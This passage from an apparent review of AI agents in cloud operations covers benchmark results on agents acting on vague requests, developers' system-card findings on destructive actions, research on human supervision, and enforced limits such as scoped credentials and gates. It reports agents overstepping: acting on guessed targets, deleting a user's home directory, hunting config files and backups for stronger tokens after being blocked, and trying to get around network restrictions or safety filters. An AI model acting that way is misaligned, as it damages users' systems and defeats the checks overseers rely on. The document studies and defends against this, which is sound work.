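DeepSeek-v4 acted far more often than the other models, so it had both the highest number of safe successes and the highest number of oversteps. Its individual actions were no worse than theirs. A team that compared models only by completed tasks would choose DeepSeek-v4, and would also get the highest number of wrong actions.

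These rates don't estimate how often an agent oversteps in everyday work. Only two of the 32 wordings are fully clear about both intent and target, and engineers presumably write clear requests more often than that. Comparing the clearest wordings with the vaguest is more informative. The last three columns of the next table cover only runs in which the agent acted.

| Wording | Acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Too broad |
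|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest intent | 72.3% | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Vaguest intent | 58.5% | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Most certain target | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Least certain target | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Smaller blast radius | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Larger blast radius | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

An uncertain target reduced safe success by far the most, from 67.9% to 8.6% of the runs in which the agent acted. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from the surroundings and acted on it without checking that the user meant it. Vague intent had a smaller effect, since an agent can often work out what to do when only one object fits the request.

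The 8.6% is a poor measure of the agents' skill, because an agent needs some luck to choose the right object when the request doesn't identify it. Agents should not act on such requests, but they often did. When the targets were least certain, even the most cautious setup acted in 36.4% of runs, and DeepSeek-v4 acted in 81.3%.

The agents acted in 65.5% of runs with the smaller blast radius and 64.0% with the larger, although a careful engineer would hesitate more before a broad or irreversible operation. DeepSeek-v4, whose rate barely changed, accounts for a disproportionate share of the runs in these averages. Three of the other four setups acted less often when the blast radius was larger, by three to five percentage points, and the fourth acted slightly more often. Outright refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. The researchers note that two levels of blast radius provide a weaker test than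 four, so agents might still respond to a more extreme contrast.

### Bounded objects and shared control planes

If an agent misreads a request about a ticket, a code branch or a build file, the damage is limited to that object, which is why the researchers call these bounded objects. Other tasks pass through a control plane that many services share, such as the rules for routing traffic, sending alerts, setting quotas or retaining data. For example, an agent trying to send more users to a new version of checkout might edit a routing rule that the payments service also depends on. The edit is reasonable and in the right place, but its effects still spread beyond checkout.

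UnderSpecBench divides its tasks among nine kinds of operational work. In the seven that mostly involve bounded objects, the share of runs in which agents acted too broadly ranged from 14.4% for handling incoming work requests to 37.6% for configuring software dependencies. In the two runtime categories, it was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. The safe success rate was 16.6% and 12.6% in these two categories, respectively, compared with 24% to 35% in the other seven.

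The researchers attribute the difference to the shared control planes. That is plausible, but tasks on different surfaces differ in many ways, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between wordings. The agents also acted more often on the runtime surfaces. No run can be both a safe success and too broad, so the published rates imply that agents acted in at least 76% of deployment runs and 90% of infrastructure runs, compared with about 65% overall. More frequent action can't explain the whole gap for infrastructure. Even if agents had acted in every infrastructure run, 77.2% of their actions would have been too broad, compared with about 55% across the benchmark. But the infrastructure figure comes from only three task families, and a few different tasks could change it substantially.

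These two surfaces matter more for cloud operations than the other seven, because an agent such as Microsoft's routes traffic, changes capacity and rolls out versions once a team lets it make changes.

### Asking instead of guessing

When an agent took no action, the researchers used a language model to classify its last message as a question the user could answer, a refusal, or a deferral. In a deferral, the agent left the task unfinished without asking anything, for example by writing a plan or describing a dry run. A human checker agreed with the model's classification of 85 out of 100 messages and could not classify seven of the other 15. Refusals never exceeded 2.5% of runs, so in practice an agent that took no action had either asked a question or deferred.

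Agents asked questions more often as the target became less certain. Vague intent had a less regular effect. Claude Code with Haiku asked in 30.2%, 33.9%, 63.1% and 49.6% of runs across the four levels, from clearest to vaguest. The researchers suggest that when the target is missing, the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, but a very vague request gives it nothing so specific to ask about. A larger blast radius prompted few extra questions, perhaps because it doesn't point to any missing fact.

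The harness also made a large difference. Codex-5.1-mini asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often ended with a plan or a dry run. The researchers think Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit tool for it, though they did not test this by adding or removing the tool. They advise teams to choose a harness with such a tool.

However, the extra questions in Codex did not lead to fewer oversteps. The overstep rate was 32.6% in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode, and the rate of safe successes was lower in Codex, at 15.5% against 25.3%. Haiku also asked more questions in Claude Code than in OpenCode but overstepped at almost the same rate. In these comparisons, the agents seem to have asked mainly when they would otherwise have stopped silently or done the right thing, so an agent that asks many questions may still guess in the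 cases where a question matters most.

When an agent asks a question in UnderSpecBench, nobody answers and the run earns no credit, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much an answer would help. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a study of software engineering tasks, lets agents get answers from a user. This improved performance on incomplete instructions by up to 74% over runs without interaction, but the models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones.

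*Ask or Assume?* (2026) tries to fix that by having one agent look for missing information and another write the code. It tests this system on a version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with details removed from the instructions. The paper reports that the system solved about 69% of tasks, compared with 61.2% for the setup used as a comparison. The system also asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones, and it performed nearly as well as agents that had the full instructions. Both studies concern code that the agent can rewrite if its first guess fails, and neither tests whether an agent will ask before it acts on a live system.

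### How far the results apply

UnderSpecBench tests the case with the least protection. Approval prompts were switched off, so engineers could not stop a wrong restart as they could in Azure's Review mode. The agents worked in simplified, containerised copies of real systems, with mock versions of some tools. They also lacked the team knowledge that often makes clear which service a colleague means. The researchers therefore describe their figures as a stress test, not a forecast of incidents. They recommend keeping a person in the loop for shared control planes, and also suggest permission limits that block actions below the level of the agent.

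Each task also accepts only one correct action, so the checker may penalise a sensible alternative. The researchers reduce this risk by basing the boundaries on documented incidents and tool behaviour, but they concede that the narrowest acceptable scope is debatable for a few tasks.

The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and none of the three was among the strongest available by late 2026. A stronger model might notice ambiguity more often, but it might also be better at inventing a convincing reason for its guess.

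### Developers' tests of newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models for destructive or unrequested actions and publish results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead an agent to delete data. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user made during the task, so it trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place.

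OpenAI then wrote a new test of whether models preserve the user's changes and avoid destructive actions. According to scores reproduced by OwnYourAI, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88, against 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. These results are good evidence that the training worked on the problem it addressed, but because the test closely resembles the training, they are weaker evidence about which of two databases an agent would choose.

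Later models did not improve steadily. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, although it described the absolute rates as low. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, OpenAI simulated the model's behaviour on internal coding traffic and saw more actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect. OpenAI, as quoted by nocode.tech, attributed this to over-eagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, so that the model treated anything not explicitly prohibited as allowed.

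Rare failures still cause losses when many people use a model. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases while running with full access and no sandbox. It tried to change the setting for a temporary directory and accidentally deleted the user's home directory.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results for OpenAI's next flagship model. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to lose data or make unauthorised transactions in realistic browsing and office settings. But the card doesn't give Sol's rate, so Astra's could be high or low, and since Sol had been worse than GPT-5.5, the comparison doesn't show how much Astra improved on GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions that models can sometimes tell when they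 are in a test, and that an absence of observed failures does not prove reliability.

Anthropic built two tests of destructive behaviour for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026 that it offered only to selected partners. In the first, which is closer to operations work, the model takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects. It has little time and no one to ask, and it could finish by taking a destructive action that nobody authorised. Another model simulates the output of the tools. Giving up too early also counts as a failure, so a model cannot score well by doing nothing. Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of runs and gave up too early in another 0.5%, a clear improvement on the earlier Claude models that Anthropic tested.

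For the second test, Anthropic collected records of its own staff's Claude Code sessions in which a model had deleted files, killed jobs or forced changes to a code repository without permission. It cut each record just before the destructive step and had Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each choose the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive, but the gap depended heavily on which model had produced the original session. Each model chose a destructive action less than half the time. The test used only sessions in which a model had already taken a destructive step, so these rates don't measure how often such situations arise.

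Anthropic's later findings are less reassuring than the 0.3% figure alone. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that reckless and destructive actions had dropped substantially since Opus 4.7. But Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, still sometimes took such actions to achieve a user's goals.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 adds evidence from internal use. Monitoring caught attempts to get around network restrictions or safety filters, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. According to Anthropic, the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases. One task can involve hundreds of responses, so the share of affected tasks could be much higher. The figure also doesn't cover mistakes an agent makes within its permissions, such as restarting the wrong service.

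These results make it likely that the newest models cause less destruction than older ones when a task gives them an incentive to. They don't overturn UnderSpecBench's main finding, because none of the developers' tests described here varies how clearly a request identifies its target. Anthropic's simulated production test measures whether a model stays within known limits, while UnderSpecBench often measures whether it notices that it doesn't know which object the user means. The 0.3% and the 27.0% to 46.3% therefore measure different failures. The developers also chose the scenarios and graded their own models. Outside researchers could provide an independent check by running the 2,208 UnderSpecBench requests on the newer models.

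The closest independent evidence so far comes from Incident-Arena, where agents running newer models sometimes changed the wrong part of the system even though they had a specific incident to repair.

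## Theory and experiments on people as supervisors

The usual safeguard against an agent making wrong repairs or overstepping is to have a person approve its changes. How much this protects a system depends on how often that person notices a wrong change. Researchers began studying this problem decades ago for chemical plants and aircraft, where machines took over routine control and people supervised them. Experiments with people supervising language-model agents are newer and smaller, and most involve programming or web searches rather than cloud operations.

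### The ironies of automation

The best-known account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). She observed that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave the operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operators watch the machine and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

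Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people learn it by trying things and seeing the results, and they recall best what they use often. The operator also has to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge worried that the supervisors of her time relied on what they had learned as manual operators, and that their successors would never have had that experience.

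The same could happen in cloud operations. An engineer who has repaired the checkout service by hand many times may know that a database problem can look like a memory shortage, but a newcomer who has only approved an agent's repairs has had little chance to learn this.

Operators also need to know what the system is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An engineer interrupted by an approval prompt has no such time to prepare. The quickest way to catch up is to read the agent's summary, but the engineer then depends on the agent's account just when that account needs checking.

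Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on something that rarely changes for only about half an hour. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit applies more to an engineer who watches an agent's output scroll past than to one who answers its prompts, since a prompt requires a response. But Bainbridge also expected operators to stop monitoring effectively once the automation had worked acceptably for a long time. That applies to prompts as well, because a person who has approved 200 sensible restarts has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

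When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and weighs more information, the person can't check them as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, that judgement is a weak test of the computer's decisions. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. She proposed that the computer work by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. She also warned that automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. The checkout restart hides a fault in a similar way, because it lowers the memory figure while the new pods go on leaking connections.

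Bainbridge's argument is based on studies of industrial plants and cockpits, and parts of it don't apply well to cloud operations. For example, fine motor skill matters little to someone typing commands. The loss of diagnostic skill is a more plausible concern, but the experiments described below lasted hours at most, which is too short to measure it.

### Complacency and bias

Later research explains more precisely how attention fails. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation complacency and the related effect of automation bias. Complacency is a lapse in monitoring that occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. An engineer who is answering the support team while an agent investigates will tend to neglect the agent, because the support team needs a response and the agent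 keeps working without one.

Automation bias is a tendency to rely on a decision aid instead of looking for evidence independently. It leads people to miss problems that the aid didn't report (omission errors) and to follow advice that is wrong (commission errors). In the checkout example, an engineer who never opens the database metrics because the agent didn't mention them makes an omission error, and approving the restart is a commission error. Parasuraman and Manzey found both effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

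However, checking less is often sensible. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who checked its output less when the stakes were low, time was short, or the AI had been right repeatedly. Some did this deliberately. Others didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, such as the AI citing an article that didn't exist. A good record on routine changes justifies checking them less, but it also makes people less careful with unusual ones.

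A chat agent also supplies much of the evidence for judging its own work, which makes it harder to supervise. Bainbridge thought it sensible to wire a plant's main gauges directly to the plant, so that operators could still read them if the computer failed. In a chat window, the agent chooses which metrics to fetch and writes the explanation, so a wrong diagnosis affects everything the engineer reads.

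### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule helps to decide which changes a person should review. A review is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the change is harmful, d is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful change, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of the review. The cost includes the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay, which can be large during an outage. The loss avoided is small if the team would notice the mistake quickly and could reverse it.

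In a hypothetical company, agents make 1,000 changes a month, 10 of them harmful. Engineers can review every change or only the 100 that look riskiest. They would catch 50% of harmful changes when they review everything, and 90% when they review only 100.

| Policy | Harmful changes reviewed | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Review 100, including 8 of the harmful ones | 8 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
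| Review 100, including 4 of the harmful ones | 4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |

If each review costs $5, reviewing every change saves money only when a harmful change costs more than $1,000 on average, because each review has a 0.5% chance of catching one (p × d = 0.005). If reviewers check only the 100 riskiest changes and eight of those are harmful, the chance rises to 7.2% (p × d = 0.072), and reviews save money when a harmful change costs more than about $69 on average.

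When the riskiest 100 changes include only four of the ten harmful ones, selective review misses more harmful changes than full review. With these catch rates, the 100 must include at least six for selective review to miss fewer. Even with only four, selective review costs less overall unless a harmful change costs more than about $3,200, because it saves $4,500 a month in reviews and misses only 1.4 more harmful changes.

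The case for selective review assumes that people pay closer attention when they see fewer prompts. If the catch rate stayed at 50%, reviewing the better subset would catch four harmful changes, one fewer than reviewing everything. Research on complacency gives some reason to expect the rate to improve, because competing tasks draw attention away. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also treats oversight capacity as limited by the reviewer's workload and the available evidence. But Bainbridge pointed out that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. An engineer who sees only the riskiest tenth of changes gets less practice at recognising normal ones.

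Selective review also depends on recognising risk beforehand. It is often easy to see how much damage a command could do, as with one that deletes a database. It is much harder to see how likely a command is to be wrong, because restarting the wrong copy of a service looks just like restarting the right one. A filter that selects commands by type would flag the deletion but might miss the restart in the checkout example. Automatic reviewers, which screen actions before a person sees them, face the same difficulty.

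The rule also treats d as fixed, although Bainbridge's argument implies that it falls as agents become more reliable. If a better agent makes half as many harmful changes and its reviewers, seeing fewer mistakes, catch half the share they used to, they catch a quarter as many harmful changes as before. Mixing in deliberate errors could keep reviewers alert, but Bainbridge rejected this for industrial automation because operators would then stop trusting the system.

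### Programmers supervising a coding agent

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment that measured d directly. The 36 participants whose results they analysed were aged 19 to 35 and knew some Python, most at an intermediate level. Each participant used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct for two of them. In another two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect, one that passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

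Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Part of that gap is the time it takes to fix the defect, so it doesn't prove that slower checking would have found more.

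Participants went beyond the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of those they did something generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's billing function ignored refunds. Rerunning the example didn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, and in 30 of those they interpreted it correctly. They fixed 26 of those 30 defects and found two others in different ways.

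In the checkout example, the agent made a similarly generic check when it reread the memory figure. To catch the agent's mistake, an engineer would have to think of a test that could prove the diagnosis wrong, such as counting open database connections after the restart.

Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

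A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

An engineer approving production changes would have some disadvantages compared with these participants. Four of every six pieces of code in the experiment were faulty, which often reminded participants that the agent could be wrong, and they could test the code freely before handing it in. An engineer can't try a restart on the production system before deciding whether to approve it. On the other hand, nothing serious depended on the experiment, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort. Experienced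 operators responsible for a real service might do better.

### Reviewing plans, steps and summaries

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can find an agent's mistakes by reading its record of what it did. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

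In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan before it began and take over the browser at any time, and the agent needed their approval before any irreversible action. Still, 16 of the 31 completed attempts gave a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The approval step didn't catch the estimates because estimating a price isn't irreversible. The approval prompt in the checkout example came too late for a similar reason.

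One participant also believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping cart, even though the browser showed two.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The checklist also took the longest, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of the differences. More informatively, many participants who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages that mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps without showing whether the agent carried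 out each one properly.

In the third study, the researchers compared the original display with a new one that combined the checklist and the full record. Participants were faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer, compared with 271 seconds with the original. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, and the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The gain came from two correct answers that people had rejected when using the original. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

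Twelve people are too few to show that the new display is useless, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a concern. The checklist marked a requirement as complete whenever the agent's own record listed it as complete. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green tick marks may have reassured people even when the marks were wrong. An operations agent that marks its own repair as verified could reassure an engineer in the same way.

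Reviewing the plan beforehand has similar weaknesses. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes an experiment on everyday tasks, with arrangements ranging from full automation to full user control of both the plan and its execution. It warns that participants may have overlooked plan steps that were convincing but wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarise the finding as evidence that involving users in planning doesn't lead them to trust the agent appropriately. *Plan-Then-Execute* also notes that people won't use an assistant if controlling it takes more effort than doing the task themselves.

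### Debugging and incident response with an assistant

During incidents, engineers often suggest a cause to the agent, and a model that tends to agree can reinforce a wrong idea. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports an experiment in which 24 people debugged machine-learning code with two chatbots, one designed to be more agreeable. Participants brought similar misconceptions to both and relied on both to a similar extent, but the agreeable chatbot confirmed their misconceptions, which led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have. An engineer who types "checkout is out of memory again, please fix it" may have a wrong diagnosis confirmed in the same way.

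Who directs the work also matters. *Who's the Leader?* (2025) studied novices debugging similar code with a language model. Those who asked open-ended questions and followed the answers accepted wrong advice more often, while those who directed the work themselves ignored good advice more often. "Please fix it" is a very open-ended request. Both studies involved inexperienced programmers, so they may overstate the problem for professional operators.

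*ARGUS* (2026) describes a system that investigates Kubernetes failures and writes a brief for the engineer on call. Its developers interviewed six practitioners, all of whom read the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis and questioned the recommended fixes. They estimated that the briefs saved 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar failures in a messaging system, but only two to five minutes on routine Kubernetes failures.

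These engineers did not just approve whatever they read, although the interviews can't show how many wrong fixes they would have caught. They questioned the fixes more than the diagnosis, where the checkout error began. After a brief named a missing software image, one participant skipped the usual Kubernetes check and went straight to the AWS console. Skipping the check is efficient when the brief is right, but it removes a chance to discover that the brief is wrong.

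### How people can supervise better

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides more evidence against the pessimistic view. It reports a randomised trial of a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails and didn't simply accept the agent's verdict when it labelled an email malicious.

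This supports the idea behind selective review, because one of the main sources of the gain was the agent's ranking of emails by priority. However, Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The result on accepting verdicts concerns emails that the agent called malicious, but it is more dangerous to accept a wrong verdict that an email is harmless. Reported emails are also numerous and fairly alike, which probably makes them easier to rank by risk than changes to a cloud system.

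A much smaller comparison, the pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), gave mixed results. Eight doctoral students repaired security flaws with and without a language model. With the model, they took an average of 13.8 minutes instead of 15.6, and their repairs passed 50% of the security tests instead of 44%, but 50% of the ordinary functionality tests instead of 56%. With eight people, any of these differences could be due to chance. The students said they trusted the model's output because they understood little about the databases and flaws involved.

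Across many kinds of work, adding a person doesn't reliably help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments on very different tasks, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Bainbridge described an aviation study in which people controlled a single variable better by hand, but an autopilot improved overall performance in a complex simulated cockpit. She concluded that automation helps most when the workload is high. The ARGUS interviews fit that pattern, since the practitioners saved the most time on the failures they knew least about.

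Training can preserve the skills that operators lose when they only supervise. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She wanted the training to teach general strategies, because operators cannot rehearse unforeseen faults. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice. A cloud team could apply this by planting faults in a staging cluster, as benchmark builders do, and having engineers repair them without the agent.

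Such exercises would help people take over, but wouldn't necessarily help them notice when they need to. Feedback on missed errors might help with that. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they began the last three. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often than before, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results more accurately. Their confidence barely changed. The study had no group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tasks.

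Better displays can make the agent's claims easier to test. *Log-Insight* (2026) describes a system that analyses logs during incidents and attaches the exact figures behind each hypothesis. For example, a report might state that one server's address appears in 15.3% of error logs and in none of the logs of successful requests. The developers say an engineer can confirm such a figure in the original database in under 30 seconds. They also report that engineers who had been reluctant to act on the system's summaries said that being able to check the figures persuaded them to do so. The developers don't report whether checking led anyone to catch a wrong diagnosis. A correct figure can also support a wrong conclusion if the system did not analyse the right data.

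Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to see what the agent had looked for and failed to find, what it had assumed, and which alternatives it had passed over. In the checkout example, if the agent had reported that it had not examined the database, the engineer would have known where to look. Bainbridge, however, was wary of displays that are too easy to read, because people remember information better when they have had to think about it. They may learn little about the system from a display that requires no thought.

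*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues against treating human variability mainly as a source of error, since training, procedures and automation work only because people adapt them to circumstances. A reviewer who is no better than the agent at reading logs can still be valuable, because the reviewer may know something the agent doesn't. In the checkout example, the most useful fact was that a colleague had deployed a new version half an hour earlier. The engineer could have learned this by asking the team, but a prompt that offers only Approve and Deny has no place to enter it. Several participants in the first Magentic-UI study complained similarly about the agent's approval prompts and asked to be able to suggest an alternative.

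## Studies of limits and checks placed before an action

People who supervise agents miss many of the agents' mistakes, so teams also limit what an agent can do and automatically check its actions before they reach the running system. Some of these measures, such as read-only logins, are long-standing operations practice, while others, such as having a second model judge each command before it runs, are new.

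### Three policies

The most cautious policy is to let the agent diagnose problems and leave every change to a person. K8sGPT and HolmesGPT normally work this way, and so did AWS's agent until August 2026. The best argument for this policy is that a wrong diagnosis does no harm until someone acts on it. The person who writes the repair also has to choose its target, and keeps practising the skills that Bainbridge expected supervisors to lose. Much of this benefit disappears if the engineer just pastes in a command the agent suggested.

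Under a second policy, the agent makes changes, but a person must approve each one first. AWS requires this for its agent's write operations, and Microsoft recommends it for production incidents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives similar advice for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Approval makes the most sense when the person knows something the metrics don't show, such as a sale starting at noon.

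The most permissive policy lets the agent act alone within fixed limits. This is Microsoft's default for incident response plans, and *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a strict technical version. Software enforces the limits the same way on every request, and the agent can make repairs at night without waiting for someone to wake up. However, someone has to choose the limits in advance, and an action within them can still be wrong.

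A team can also apply different policies to different actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a book-length review, recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, using separate evidence for each class. The team would then disregard an agent's good record on restarts when deciding whether it may change traffic routes.

### What the agent's credentials allow

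A read-only credential is the simplest way to enforce a diagnosis-only policy, because the control plane rejects any change the model attempts. In the checkout example, the restart would have failed, but the engineer would still have received the misdiagnosis and might have run the same restart.

A short-lived credential expires after a set time, often an hour or less. It stops an agent from using access granted for tonight's repair to make changes next week. Until it expires, the agent can still use it for a mistaken restart. AWS reduces this risk by issuing credentials that work only for the operation the operator approved.

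If staging and production have separate credentials, an agent that holds only the staging credential can't restart the production copy of checkout, even if it has confused the two environments. But some resources serve both. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of an agent that thinks a shared resource exists only for testing. If both copies of the shop use one message queue, an agent with only staging access could empty the queue and lose real orders.

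These protections fail if the agent can find a stronger credential. In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent got a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, describes an agent that tried to clear a lock through an administrative address it had found in the documentation. The agent tried every credential it had come across, including an administrator's token in a backup file. All seven attempts failed because a gate outside the agent blocked the operation regardless of the credential.

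### Rules that the platform enforces

Many teams write their rules in a file that the agent reads at the start of a task. The file can influence what the agent tries to do, but Jarmak points out that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of the agent's capabilities. Jarmak also points out that a review is only advice if a reviewer's rejection is logged but nothing stops the command.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* compares a written rules file with an enforced gate. The gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. With a neutral file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The gate prevented all crossings where it was in force, but the agents seldom tried to cross. A team could therefore run an agent for weeks under a rules file alone and wrongly conclude that the file was preventing crossings.

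Another reason to enforce limits outside the model is that logs and tickets can contain text that an agent mistakes for instructions. A limit that the platform enforces still holds when this happens.

A platform rule might forbid anyone from opening a database to the public internet. The control plane would reject that change whether an agent or an engineer requested it. It would still allow an agent to connect the checkout service to the wrong internal database, because no rule forbids that. People can only write rules against mistakes they have thought of, often because those mistakes have already happened.

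Deletion protection is a narrower rule attached to a single resource, such as a database. While it is on, the control plane rejects any request to delete the database. The protection doesn't stop an agent from deleting every row in the database's tables. An agent with permission to change the database's settings could also switch the protection off as one step in a cleanup, so that permission should belong to a different identity.

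### Reviewing a Terraform plan

The plan that Terraform prints before it changes anything can show consequences that aren't visible in the edited file. For example, Terraform can't change some database settings in place, so a one-line edit may produce a plan to delete the database and create a new one.

However, the plan doesn't show whether anyone is using a resource. Suppose an agent removes an old database from the files because no application in the repository refers to it, but the finance team's monthly report still reads from it. The plan correctly shows one deletion. A reviewer who also believes the database is unused will approve it. To catch the mistake, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the plan, such as a list of recent connections.

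The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes giving the reviewer a package with more than a proposed change or a chat transcript. It would also contain the preconditions, the checks already completed, a gradual release plan, the triggers for reversing the change, and links to the evidence. For the old database, one precondition could be that nothing has connected to it for two months. The survey adds that such a package doesn't guarantee a good decision.

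Reviewers also need to check for broadened permissions, not just deletions. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares changes that humans and agents proposed to infrastructure files on GitHub. It flags 9.8% of human changes as broadening permissions, against 14.2% and 9.5% in two groups of agent changes. It flags 8.5% of human changes as destructive, against 4.5% and 1.6% in the same two agent groups. Changes in both agent groups were therefore flagged much more often for broadening permissions than for being destructive. The figures don't show how many of the proposed changes reached a running system.

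*TerraProbe* (2026), which studies deceptive fixes that language models make to Terraform files, recommends stricter rules for access. A pipeline should reject any repair that touches permissions or networks if it can't produce a plan. If the plan contains a wildcard, a symbol that can grant access to everything of a given type, an automatic check should hold the repair for review. A person should review any repair to a high-privilege resource, even when it passes every automatic check.

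### A fixed set of actions

The limits described so far let the agent write any command and then block some of them. Bindschaedler replaces free-form commands with seven typed actions, each with a named service as its target and a few permitted settings. The agent can restart a service, stop sending it traffic, restore the traffic, cut off a failing dependency, limit the rate of requests, change capacity, or return a configuration to its previous version.

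The system is meant partly to make restarts safer. In records of requests from Alibaba's services, restarting one service affected a median of eight others and a maximum of 177. The system uses recent traces to work out which services depend on each other and which of them a repair may touch.

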